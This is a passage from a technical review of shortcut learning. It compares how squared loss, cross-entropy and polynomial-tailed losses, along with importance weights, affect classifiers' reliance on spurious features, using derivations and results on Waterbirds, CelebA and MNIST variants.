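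The spread matters because a weight on any direction turns the random variation along that direction into variation in the output, which the squared loss penalises across all the data. The weight helps only the examples in the cluster that needs it, so a small cluster gets less weight than a large one. The average variance appears in this formula where λ appears in the formula for weight decay.

This imbalance remains at the end of training, and further training doesn't remove it. The secondary feature is weak here because few examples support it, rather than because of starvation, in which another feature uses up the error. The smaller cluster's weight depends on its own size, its own centre and the average spread. Moving the larger cluster's centre further out would strengthen that cluster's direction without changing the smaller cluster's weight.

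Lim and colleagues conclude that a preference for large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning, since the squared loss has a fixed target. Their Corollary 3.3 extends the argument to cross-entropy with a very strong penalty on the logits. They list as a weakness of their theory that the eigenvalue grows with the distance of a cluster's centre while the weight wₖ shrinks, so the feature learned fastest need not have the largest final weight. By their formula, however, the weight shrinks only once πₖ‖μₖ‖² exceeds the average variance. Below that point, a more distant centre increases both the eigenvalue and the weight.

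To test the second proposition outside linear models, they trained a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters in the plane, all equally far from the origin. The two clusters on the horizontal axis represented the shortcut. When the clusters were very tight, changing their relative sizes did not move the decision boundary. When they were more spread out, the boundary tilted as the horizontal clusters grew, and a point's horizontal position had more influence on its predicted label. The formula predicts this pattern, although four clusters in two dimensions are much simpler than photographs.

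### Measurements on images

For image networks, Lim and colleagues measured how well a set of labels lines up with the strong directions of the kernel. They call this the labels' availability:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Here g is the list of labels (+1 or −1), K is the kernel matrix computed from the actual network, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. A high value means the network should learn these labels quickly.

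They compared the true labels with a "shortcut label" based on the network's mistakes. They grouped the test images by true label and spurious attribute, and gave each group the label that the network predicted for most of its members. On Waterbirds, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 recognised 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land, so the shortcut label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the shortcut label is "blond" only for blond women.

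They also used two sets of handwritten digits in which colour (Colored-MNIST) or a small patch in the corner (Patched-MNIST) agreed with the label for 95% of the training images. The table shows the availability of the shortcut label minus that of the true label after 1,000 training steps, over five runs:

| Data | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 |
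| CelebA | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 |
| Patched-MNIST | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |

The average difference is positive in every row and about as large with the squared loss as with cross-entropy. But the Waterbirds result is fragile. With cross-entropy, the variation between runs is three times the difference. In addition, the shortcut label differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land, and the training set has 56 of those images. Lim and colleagues computed availability from 500 random training images, so only about six images in each sample could have produced the difference.

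Their accuracy figures compare the losses more directly. A small network trained on Colored-MNIST reached about 92% accuracy on test images where colour was uninformative, compared with more than 98% when trained on the original digits. This gap was about the same under cross-entropy and the squared loss. On Waterbirds, test predictions matched the shortcut label about 83% and the true label about 82% of the time under both losses. If saturation were the main reason the networks relied on colour or background, the squared loss should have done visibly better.

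Two further experiments show that the kernel's strong directions do not determine which feature the network relies on. On pictures of dogs and cats whose fur colour was a shortcut, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with cross-entropy relied on the colour, and the shortcut label had the higher availability. Pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, reversed both results. In the second experiment, the birds in Waterbirds were shrunk by 40% and the network was trained from scratch. It first learned to classify every image as a landbird, since most training images show landbirds. At that point the background label had a lower availability than the true label, but the final predictions followed the background more closely.

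### When the two losses give the same classifier

For some training data, the squared loss and the logistic loss lead to the same final classifier. A support vector is a training example to which the max-margin solution gives a margin of exactly 1. If every example is a support vector, the max-margin solution also meets every target of the squared loss, and no parameters with a smaller norm can. Gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero, finds these smallest-norm parameters, and gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the same direction. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) uses a general version of this fact for kernels, in which the two classifiers are identical exactly when every training example is a support vector.

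Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved that this happens in linear models with enough features. For n training examples with d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, a sufficient condition is

d > 10 n ln n + n − 1

The result then holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2/n. A training set of 1,000 examples would need about 70,000 features. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) proved in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* that, for independent features, the number of features has to grow faster than the number of examples, so a fixed number of features per example is not enough. They also proved that with Gaussian features the change from some to all examples being support vectors is abrupt.

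A dominant feature makes the condition much harder to meet. When the features have different variances, Muthukumar and colleagues require the sum of all the variances to be at least

72 (‖λ‖₂ · n√(ln n) + λ_max · n√n ln n + 1)

where λ_max is the largest variance and ‖λ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared variances. With 1,000 examples, the second term alone requires a total variance about 16 million times that of the strongest feature. The theorem is stricter than it needs to be. In a simulation with 529 examples and 12,167 features of two different strengths, every example became a support vector under settings that violate the condition. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and related work points the same way. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) gives a condition for two Gaussian classes that becomes harder to satisfy as the class mean moves away from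 the origin, and its simulations found fewer support vectors when the mean was larger.

The equivalence between the max-margin and squared-loss solutions can fail even with very few examples. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) shows two fits to 32 training points. In one, the solutions coincide. In the other, the features are less evenly weighted, only 18 of the 32 points are support vectors, and the solutions visibly differ.

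When the two losses have the same solution, they suppress the same secondary features to the same degree. This happens in both noise-free examples above, although each has only two features. When every training example contains two cues, both losses divide the output between the cues in the ratio a² to b². When one feature is common and the other is rare, the max-margin solution gives the rare feature no weight. The squared loss also ends up giving it no weight, but gets there much sooner.

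The two losses can also lead to opposite results. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the model trained with cross-entropy relied on the shortcut. The task has more examples than coordinates, and one coordinate is the label itself. Only one set of weights gives every example a margin of 1, and it puts all the weight on the label coordinate. Squared-loss training would therefore end with no weight on the shortcut. This result requires a secondary feature that predicts the label perfectly and without noise, which real images do not have.

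### Accuracy in practice

Large comparisons of the two losses have mostly measured ordinary test accuracy. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) trained language, speech and image models of the time with both losses. The squared loss did as well or better in 22 of 28 tasks, and its results varied less between random starting points in 21. Among the image models, cross-entropy was clearly better only for EfficientNet on ImageNet, with 77.0% accuracy compared with 74.6% for the squared loss.

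The squared loss needed some changes to work this well. Hui and Belkin removed the softmax, retuned the learning rate, and rescaled the loss for most tasks with 42 or more classes. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, they set the target for the correct class to 30 instead of 1 and multiplied its error term by 15. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) avoids this tuning by adding a squared-loss term to cross-entropy. The term is the average squared logit of the incorrect classes, so a confident prediction still leaves some gradient. This combination was best or tied for best on 24 of 34 tasks when compared with cross-entropy and the rescaled squared loss.

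These results rule out the idea that the squared loss is simply a worse way to train classifiers. They provide little evidence about suppression, because a shortcut that works on the training data usually works on ordinary test data too, so a network that relied on it entirely could still score well.

### Overwriting features that the network has already learned

A gradient that never shrinks can also do damage in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and training on the second often destroys what it learned from the first. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) derives how this forgetting depends on the loss when both tasks share one output layer. No example in the second task belongs to a class from the first, so the target for every old class is zero.

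Let fᵢ be the activation of feature i on an example, let φᵢ be the vector that represents this feature inside the network, and let w_c be the output weights for an old class c. For each old class, an average training step with learning rate η then changes φᵢ by

- −η · E[logit_c · fᵢ] · w_c under the squared loss
- −η · E[p_c · fᵢ] · w_c under cross-entropy

where E is the average over the new examples and p_c is the probability that the network gives to the old class. Both terms weaken the features that the old class depends on. Suppose that an image from the second task has a logit of 5 for its correct class and 1 for an old class. Ignoring all other classes, the factor multiplying fᵢ is 1 under the squared loss and 0.018 under cross-entropy. Once the network is confident about the new examples, cross-entropy almost stops changing the old features, while the squared loss continues until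 the old class's logit is zero.

Saturation protects the old features here because the tiny gradients that can keep a network from learning new features also keep it from erasing old ones. The protection is weakest at the start of the second task, when the outputs for the new classes are untrained and the network may still assign new images to old classes with high probability. Masip and colleagues therefore suggest that cross-entropy may cause less forgetting than the squared loss if the classes are easy enough to separate, but they did not compare the two losses experimentally.

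## What do exponential and polynomial tails do once the training data are fitted?

Under exponential, logistic and polynomial-tailed losses, the weights of a linear model keep growing after it has fitted all its training data. From then on, the tail of the loss determines how the gradient is divided among the examples. An exponential tail eventually gives nearly all the influence to the examples with the smallest margins, whereas a polynomial tail lets every example keep some influence permanently.

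### Why an exponential tail leads to the max-margin solution

Suppose the weights of a linear model have reached their final direction and only their scale s still grows. Take two examples whose margins are s and 1.5s. Under the exponential loss, their gradient weights are e^(−s) and e^(−1.5s), so the second example has 0.61 times the influence of the first at s = 1, 0.0067 times at s = 10 and 0.000045 times at s = 20. Under the loss 1/m, where m is the margin, the factor is 1/1.5², or 0.44, at every scale.

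Soudry and colleagues build their max-margin theorem on this difference. Once the scale is large, practically the whole gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margin. The weights are the sum of all past gradients plus a starting point that becomes negligible, so their final direction must be a combination of those few examples. Rescaled so that the smallest margin is 1, it has the form

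ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 for every example whose margin exceeds 1

These are the conditions that identify the max-margin solution. The argument also explains why the weights grow logarithmically. If the weights are ŵ log t, they grow at the rate ŵ/t. An example with a margin of log t has a gradient weight of e^(−log t) = 1/t, so the growth rate and the gradient both scale as 1/t.

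For almost all datasets, the distance between the weights' current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the training time. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, proves that rough alignment comes much earlier, but the guarantee is weak. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the best achievable margin with unit-length weights is γ, the guarantee typically extends only to a cosine of about √γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 0.01.

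### Which tails have this limit

The tail need not be exactly exponential. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) write the gradient weight as g(m) = e^(−f(m)). They require the loss to be smooth (analytic), strictly decreasing to zero, and convex for large margins. The gradient weight must eventually fall below m^(−M) for every power M, so f must grow faster than log m. Finally, m·f′(m) must have a limit, possibly infinite, which rules out tails that oscillate.

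Two examples with margins m and cm, where c > 1, show the reason for these conditions. The second has e^(−[f(cm) − f(m)]) times the influence of the first. Under the conditions, f(cm) − f(m) grows without limit as m grows, so the second example's relative influence vanishes. For the loss 1/m^α, f is (α + 1) log m plus a constant, so the difference is always (α + 1) log c and the relative influence stays the same.

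A tail can be much heavier than exponential and still qualify. With g(m) = e^(−√m), an example with a margin of 15 has 0.49 times the influence of one with a margin of 10, but an example with a margin of 1,500 has 0.0008 times the influence of one with a margin of 1,000. Nacson and colleagues prove that all such losses lead to the max-margin direction in linear networks of any depth, assuming that the loss reaches zero and that the weights and gradients each settle into a direction.

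They also asked which tail converges fastest. With a fixed step size, none of the tails they analysed improves on the exponential's 1/log t rate, and lighter tails such as e^(−m²) are slower. They found this surprising and offer no intuitive explanation. According to *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025), research on such limits beyond the logistic loss and its close relatives is very scarce.

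### The direction under a polynomial tail

The limiting direction for a polynomial tail is easier to find if we replace gradient descent with a simpler problem. Let w̄(B) be the weights that minimise the training loss among all weights of norm at most B. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) proves that, on separable data, gradient descent with small steps converges in direction if and only if w̄(B) does as B grows, and that both converge to the same direction. The theorem covers every convex loss that strictly decreases to zero.

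The proof relies on the fact that a small gradient step on a convex function never moves the weights further from a point with a lower loss. As long as the weights have norm at most B, w̄(B) is such a point, so no step moves them further from w̄(B). The same holds for every larger B.

For the loss 1/m^α, the constrained problem is easy. Doubling all the weights divides every example's loss by 2^α, so the best direction is the same at every norm. It is the unit-length θ that minimises

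Σᵢ 1/(yᵢ xᵢ·θ)^α

among those that classify every example correctly. Every example contributes to this sum, including those far from the decision boundary.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three clouds of points in the plane, one negative and two positive. The max-margin direction points straight to the right. Gradient descent follows it under the exponential loss, but under 1/(1 + m) and 1/(1 + m)² the upper positive cloud pulls the direction away. (A direction need not exist at all. They also construct a convex loss that alternates between e^(−m) and 1/m over ever longer stretches, so that the norm-constrained solution swings back and forth forever.)

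Under a loss with a polynomial tail, many copies of a common example can leave a rare one with a very small margin. One of their datasets has n − 1 copies of the point (0.1, 0.1) and a single point (0.6, −0.8), all with a positive label. The max-margin direction gives every point a margin of 0.136, however many copies there are. Under the loss 1/m, the single point's margin is 0.079 when n = 100 and 0.028 when n = 1,000. For the loss 1/m^α, this margin shrinks like n^(−1/(α+1)), and their lower bound shows that it shrinks no faster on any dataset with a fixed maximum margin.

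*Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020) proves a better guarantee for most of the data. Late in training with this loss, all but a share p of the examples have a margin of at least (γ/2)·p^(1/α), measured with the weights scaled to unit length. The bound does not depend on the size of the dataset, but the share p could consist entirely of the exceptions.

### One dataset under three losses

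A small dataset illustrates the differences. Every example belongs to the positive class. In 95% of them, the ordinary examples, both features equal 1. In the other 5%, the exceptions, only the second feature is present. The first feature might be water in the background of a picture, and the second might be webbed feet. The margin is w₁ + w₂ on the ordinary examples and w₂ on the exceptions, and both weights start at zero.

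Under the squared loss, gradient descent follows

dw₁/dt = 0.95 (1 − w₁ − w₂)

dw₂/dt = 0.95 (1 − w₁ − w₂) + 0.05 (1 − w₂)

Both right-hand sides are zero only when w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 0, so the ratio w₁/w₂ ends at 0. The fast mode, with a rate of 1.93, brings the ordinary examples close to their target with nearly equal weights on the two features. The slow mode, with a rate of 0.025, then moves the weight from the first feature to the second.

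Under the exponential loss,

dw₁/dt = 0.95 e^(−w₁−w₂)

dw₂/dt = 0.95 e^(−w₁−w₂) + 0.05 e^(−w₂)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dw₂/dw₁ = 1 + (0.05/0.95) e^(w₁), and integrating from zero gives

w₂ = w₁ + (0.05/0.95)(e^(w₁) − 1)

Because w₂ eventually grows exponentially in w₁, the ratio w₁/w₂ again tends to 0, as the max-margin theorem requires, but it does so extremely slowly. At w₁ = 3, w₂ is 4.0 and the ratio is still 0.75, although the loss has already fallen to 0.0018. At w₁ = 5, w₂ is 12.8 and the ratio is 0.39, with a loss of 0.00000016. Integrating dt = e^(w₁+w₂)/0.95 dw₁ along this curve gives the time.

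Under the loss 1/m, the final weights must be parallel to the gradient, because otherwise their direction would still be changing. Writing r for w₁/w₂, this means

r = [0.95/(1 + r)²] / [0.95/(1 + r)² + 0.05] = 19/(19 + (1 + r)²)

The solution is r = 0.85. Training that starts from zero requires a version of the loss that is finite at zero, such as 1/(1 + m), which gives the same limiting ratio. With this loss, the ratio falls from 0.95 at the start to 0.88 after 420 units of training time and 0.85 after six million. Lighter polynomial tails give smaller ratios, 0.77 for 1/m² and 0.37 for 1/m¹⁰, but no polynomial tail gives a ratio of 0.

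| Ratio w₁/w₂ | Time, squared loss | Time, exponential loss | Time, 1/(1 + m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 420 | never |
| 0.39 | 23 | 6 million | never |
| 0.10 | 69 | about 10³² | never |

All three losses have a gradient weight of 1 at a margin of zero, so the times can be compared. The exponential loss and the squared loss have the same limit here, but only the squared loss comes near it in a realistic amount of training.

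The exceptions' share of the total gradient weight explains the difference between the two tails. It starts at 5% under both. Under the exponential loss, it rises to 51% at a ratio of 0.75 and 89% at a ratio of 0.39, and it tends to 100%. Under 1/m, it levels off at 15%.

### Redundant features and unexplained examples

In this dataset, saturation weakens the training signal for the first feature, which is redundant because every example that has it also has the second. Saturation also shifts influence to the exceptions, the only examples that the first feature does not help explain. Whether this is good or bad depends on which feature we want the network to learn.

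The earlier linear example, with a bird feature of ±1 and a background feature of ±3 that agrees with the label 95% of the time, shows the favourable side. With w₁ as the background weight and w₂ as the bird weight, the ordinary images have the margin w₂ + 3w₁ and the exceptions have w₂ − 3w₁. Under the exponential loss, the background weight stops growing when the two groups push on it equally hard:

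0.95 e^(−3w₁) = 0.05 e^(3w₁)

This happens at w₁ = (ln 19)/6, or 0.49. The bird weight keeps growing like log t, so the ratio of background weight to bird weight falls from 0.20 after 24 units of training time to 0.08 after 1,000 and 0.04 after a million. Under 1/m the ratio stays at 0.20. Since the background feature is three times as large, it then contributes 0.6 times as much to the output as the bird, and the exceptions have only a quarter of the margin of ordinary images. The heavier tail favours the dominant feature here because images that the background already explains continue to influence training.

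A heavier tail helps a redundant feature, but often not by much. In the earlier class where only a tenth of the examples have the rare feature, its weight under the 1/m tail settles at 8.6% of the common feature's, compared with 0 under the exponential loss and 10% under a loss that never saturates. The feature's rarity, which doesn't depend on the tail, is mostly what keeps its weight small in that case.

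The transfer of influence to exceptions takes time, though far less than the approach to the max-margin direction. Shamir studied a dataset with a majority of points at (1, 0) and a minority at (−1/2, 3γ). In his illustration, with 90% of the points in the majority, gradient descent at first moves almost straight along the first axis, which makes the minority's margins negative. It curves towards the minority only once the majority has a large enough margin. If the minority's share is ε, gradient descent on the logistic loss with a step size of at most 1 needs at least

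19/(480 γ² ε)

steps before it classifies the minority correctly. For γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, that is about 7,900 steps. He also proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the share of misclassified training points never falls more slowly than 1/(γ²t), so in a linear model the exceptions do get their turn within a realistic training run.

A model can fit the exceptions and still use the shortcut. The max-margin solution does not use the background in these small examples, but Puli and colleagues prove that it does in other data. The max-margin limit is also specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam have a different limit.

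### Importance weights

If exceptions have too little influence, an obvious remedy is to multiply their loss by a larger fixed number during training, called an importance weight. The standard weight for an example is the frequency of that kind of example in the test data divided by its frequency in the training data, so rare groups get large weights.

With an exponential tail and a model that fits all its training data, such weights have no effect in the limit. Wang and colleagues give a short argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies do not change which model parameters give every example a margin of at least 1, so the max-margin solution stays the same.

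Importance weights do change how long training takes. If they give the two groups in the 95/5 dataset equal total influence at the start, the exponential loss reaches a ratio of 0.39 after 10 units of training time instead of six million. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which studies loss weighting when only the last layer is retrained, likewise summarises earlier theory as showing that weighting the common losses leaves the learned model unchanged but can speed up convergence on imbalanced data.

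A polynomial tail retains the weights. Wang and colleagues prove that with importance weights ωᵢ, gradient descent converges to the unit-length direction θ that minimises

Σᵢ ωᵢ/(yᵢ xᵢ·θ)^α

again among the directions that classify everything correctly. The starting point, the switching point β and the shape of the loss below β make no difference. In the 95/5 dataset with the loss 1/m, equalising the two groups lowers the final ratio from 0.85 to 0.35. Squaring those importance weights lowers it to 0.05.

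Their second theorem shows that such exaggerated weights can be the right ones. The two classes are clusters with perpendicular centres of length ‖μ‖, the training set has n examples in d dimensions with d much larger than n, and one class has τ times as many examples as the other. The test data are balanced. If α = 1 and the minority's weight lies between τ³/2 and 2τ³, then with high probability the test error is at most

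exp(−c n‖μ‖⁴/(τ d))

for some constant c. The standard weight would be τ.

A rough calculation explains the cube. In so many dimensions the examples are nearly perpendicular, so each example's margin m is roughly proportional to the gradient it has contributed. In the limit, m is then proportional to ω/m², where ω is the example's weight, so m grows as the cube root of ω. The two classes balance when a minority example contributes τ times as much as a majority example, which requires a weight of τ³.

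A third theorem shows that the max-margin solution's test error in the same setting is at least 1/8, with high probability, when τ is at least a constant times √n‖μ‖²/√d. Both theorems apply in a range of settings where the polynomial-tailed error goes to zero as the dimension grows but the max-margin error does not.

Their 2021 experiments used two image tasks. In the first, a small convolutional network learned to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set. In the second, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 learned to recognise blond hair in a 2% sample of CelebA, where the four groups ranged in size from 33 to 1,446 images. The networks trained without regularisation until well after they had fitted every training image, and the test sets were balanced. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs. "Exaggerated" means the standard weights were squared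 for CelebA and raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs.

| Loss | Importance weights | CelebA | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 79.6% | 60.5% |
| Cross-entropy | standard | 79.3% | 57.8% |
| Cross-entropy | exaggerated | 78.7% | 57.4% |
| Polynomial-tailed | none | 78.5% | 56.4% |
| Polynomial-tailed | standard | 80.7% | 60.4% |
| Polynomial-tailed | exaggerated | 82.7% | 63.0% |

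The weights raised accuracy only with the polynomial-tailed loss. There, the exaggerated weights added 4.2 points on CelebA and 6.6 on cats and dogs. Without weights, the polynomial-tailed loss did worse than cross-entropy on both tasks. The same pattern appears in the linear examples, where a heavy tail without weights favours the majority.

With α and the exponent tuned, the polynomial-tailed loss raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.1% to 53.3%, a smaller gain than other remedies achieved. Cross-entropy with standard weights reached 84.9% when training stopped at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which is better than any of the fully trained networks in the table. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size gave 72.1% with ordinary cross-entropy, with a standard error of 8.6 points.

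Later work supports the contrast between exponential and polynomial tails but adds little evidence from large networks. *Contextures* (2025) trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, with and without importance weights, and compared the two directions it learned. The difference settled at about 0.06 under the logistic loss, but exceeded 0.22 and was still growing under the polynomial-tailed loss. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyses the benefit of stopping early, but only for the squared loss.

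### Losses that weight examples by confidence

Two other losses weight examples according to p, the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p)^k, often with k = 2, which reduces the influence of examples that the model already classifies confidently. Generalised cross-entropy is (1 − p^q)/q for some q between 0 and 1. Its gradient is p^q times that of cross-entropy, so it gives relatively more weight to examples that the model already gets right.

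| Loss | Gradient weight at m = −5 | m = 0 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0067 |
| Focal, k = 2 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.0000009 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.030 | 0.31 | 0.0067 |

Focal loss and generalised cross-entropy still have exponential tails. For large margins, the focal weight is about 3e^(−3m) when k = 2, and generalised cross-entropy becomes indistinguishable from ordinary cross-entropy. The theorem of Nacson and colleagues therefore implies that a linear model that drives either loss to zero still approaches the max-margin direction, provided that its weights and gradients settle into a direction. The choice of loss affects the path the model takes to get there.

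If there are again 19 ordinary images at a margin of 5 for every exception at −5, the exceptions contribute 89% of the total gradient weight under cross-entropy and practically all of it under focal loss. Focal loss therefore shifts influence to exceptions faster, but redundant features also lose their gradient sooner.

Under generalised cross-entropy the exceptions supply only 19%, so training does little to correct a network that has learned a shortcut. Some debiasing methods use this by training one model with generalised cross-entropy so that it relies on the shortcut, then training a second model with extra weight on the examples the first gets wrong.

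## Why can cross-entropy keep a shortcut when another feature predicts the label perfectly?

The max-margin solution gives the background no weight in the small bird-and-background examples, but in other data it can depend on a shortcut, even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli and colleagues prove this for the linear task that they also used against the starvation theorem. In symbols, each input is

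x = (B·z, y, δ)

Here z is the sign of the shortcut, B is its size, the label y is the "stable feature", and δ contains d − 2 standard normal noise values. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples.

In the run described earlier (d = 300, B = 10 and 1,000 training examples), the model classified every training example correctly and reached a training loss of about 10⁻⁹. Its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, but on only about 30% of the exceptions, where the shortcut disagreed with the label.

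These two accuracies determine the relative sizes of the weights. On a new example, the noise adds a normally distributed amount to the margin, and its standard deviation r is the length of the noise weights. An accuracy of 90% means that the shortcut and the stable feature together contribute 1.28r, and an accuracy of 30% means that they contribute −0.52r. The shortcut's contribution B·w_z is therefore about 0.90r and the stable feature's weight w_y is about 0.38r, so the model relied on the shortcut more than twice as much as on the stable feature.

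### Why the noise matters

Without the noise, the task has only four distinct inputs. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur pointed out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) that the max-margin solution then ignores the shortcut. Ordinary examples require w_y + B·w_z ≥ 1 and exceptions require w_y − B·w_z ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w_y ≥ 1, so the smallest weights that satisfy both are w_y = 1 and w_z = 0.

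Noise gives the model another way to fit the exceptions. Each training example has its own random vector δ, and in enough dimensions a linear model can use these vectors to memorise individual examples.

If some weights u put nothing on the stable feature and still give every training example a margin of at least 1, the stable feature alone is not the max-margin solution. Its squared norm is 1. A mixture with a small positive share ε of u and a share 1 − ε of the stable feature also gives every example a margin of at least 1, but its squared norm is (1 − ε)² + ε²‖u‖², which is less than 1 when ε is small enough. If no such u exists, the stable feature alone is the max-margin solution. The max-margin solution therefore uses the shortcut or the noise exactly when the two together could fit the training data without the stable feature.

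Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained a model on a similar task with and without noise. In both cases it learned the shortcut first. Without noise, it then shifted to the stable feature and classified new exceptions correctly, but with noise it memorised the exceptions and never shifted. They also prove that with many examples, vanishing weight decay, enough noise dimensions and a large enough shortcut, the model's predictions on new examples follow the shortcut.

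### The norm argument

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues says when the shortcut outweighs the stable feature. Let n be the number of training examples and k the number of exceptions among them, with k < n/10. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that if n > N₀ and

d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin solution has

B·w_z > w_y

On a new exception, the shortcut and the stable feature then add up to a negative margin. The noise is equally likely to raise or lower this margin, so accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%.

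The proof compares the norms of two kinds of classifier. The first ignores the stable feature and uses the weights

w_z = β/B, w_y = 0, w_noise = γ Σⱼ yⱼδⱼ

where the sum runs over the exceptions. The shortcut adds β to the margin of every ordinary example and subtracts β from every exception. The noise weights then repair the exceptions. For each exception, the sum contains that example's own noise vector, whose squared length is about d, so its margin rises by about γd. The products with other noise vectors average zero and typically add up to about γ√(kd). The gain grows like d and the disturbance only like √d.

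When d is large enough, β ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 2/d are sufficient. Ordinary examples have a margin of about 1, and exceptions have −1 + 2 = 1. The squared norm is about

1/B² + 4k/d

The first term is small because the shortcut is large, so a small weight on it has a large effect. The second term depends on the number of exceptions, not on the size of the training set.

The second kind of classifier relies on the stable feature at least as much as on the shortcut. Take all k exceptions and 9k ordinary examples, and average their margins. The shortcut contributes 0.8·B·w_z to this average, which is at most 0.8·w_y, so the two features contribute at most 1.8·w_y. The noise vectors largely cancel, leaving an average of length √(d/(10k)). For the average margin to reach 1, the squared norm must be at least about

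1/(1.8² + d/(10k))

With 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, d = 100,000 and B = 100, this lower bound is 0.0097. The shortcut classifier needs about 0.004, or 0.006 allowing for the random products, so the max-margin solution must favour the shortcut.

### How many dimensions it takes

An earlier paper, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), used a similar norm argument for models with more parameters than training examples. Such overparameterisation makes memorisation easy, but a model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions. Corollary 1 of Puli and colleagues therefore allows d = τn with τ below 1, provided that

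k < n · min(1/10, τ/(C₁ log(3n)))

The constants severely limit when this guarantee applies. In the proof, C₁ is about 5.6 million, so with 1,000 examples and a single exception, Theorem 1 requires about 45 million dimensions. The corollary applies only to training sets with more than 100 million examples and an exception rate below one in 100 million.

A direct calculation gives more realistic numbers. Let m be the margin that the shortcut and the stable feature give an example. In a large dataset, noise weights of length r can raise every margin to 1 if

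E[max(0, 1 − m + r·g)²] ≤ r² · d/n

where g is a standard normal number and E averages over g and the examples. Minimising w_y² + w_z² + r² under this condition gives the approximate max-margin solution. The table shows the result for 1,000 examples, 10% exceptions and B = 10, next to the accuracies that Puli and colleagues measured.

| d | Stable feature, w_y | Shortcut, B·w_z | Test accuracy at max margin | Measured test accuracy |
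|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 100% | below 40% |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 51% | about 50% (with very light weight decay) |

The shortcut first gets some weight at about 256 dimensions, where the shortcut and the noise together can just fit the data. It overtakes the stable feature at about 750 dimensions, which is still fewer than the number of examples. The shortcut can therefore overtake the stable feature without overparameterisation, even when a tenth of the examples are exceptions.

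However, the main experiment, with d = 300, illustrates the theorem poorly. At that size, the max-margin solution depends almost entirely on the stable feature. A classifier with the measured accuracies would need a squared norm of at least about 1.5 to give every training example a margin of 1, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone. So either training was still far from its limit, or the optimiser has a different limit, as Adam does. The shortcut also kept some weight in the run with d = 200, although the max-margin solution gives it none.

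### Memorisation in image networks

Networks trained on Waterbirds show signs of the same kind of memorisation. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction on a training image depends on having trained on that image. The dependence was stronger for the exceptional groups, such as waterbirds on land, than for ordinary images. They then trained networks with logits corrected using predictions from models that had not seen the image. This made the dependence weaker and more even across groups, and raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1%.

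*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation to a small share of a network's neurons. Interfering with these neurons sharply lowered training accuracy on the exceptional groups but barely changed it on the others. This helps explain how a network can fit all 56 waterbirds on land without learning much about waterbirds in general. The finding does not establish that the network memorises because of a preference for small norms, since any method that drives the training loss to zero has to fit those images.

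### Uniform margins

A classifier that combines the shortcut with noise usually gives the training examples unequal margins, whereas the stable feature alone gives them all the same one. Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues uses this difference. If d < n and a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin b, then with probability 1 its weights are

w = (0, b, 0, …, 0)

Requiring equal margins gives n equations in only d weights, and when the noise is random, only the stable feature satisfies them all. Puli and colleagues conclude that training should aim for uniform margins and propose several losses that penalise margins beyond a target.

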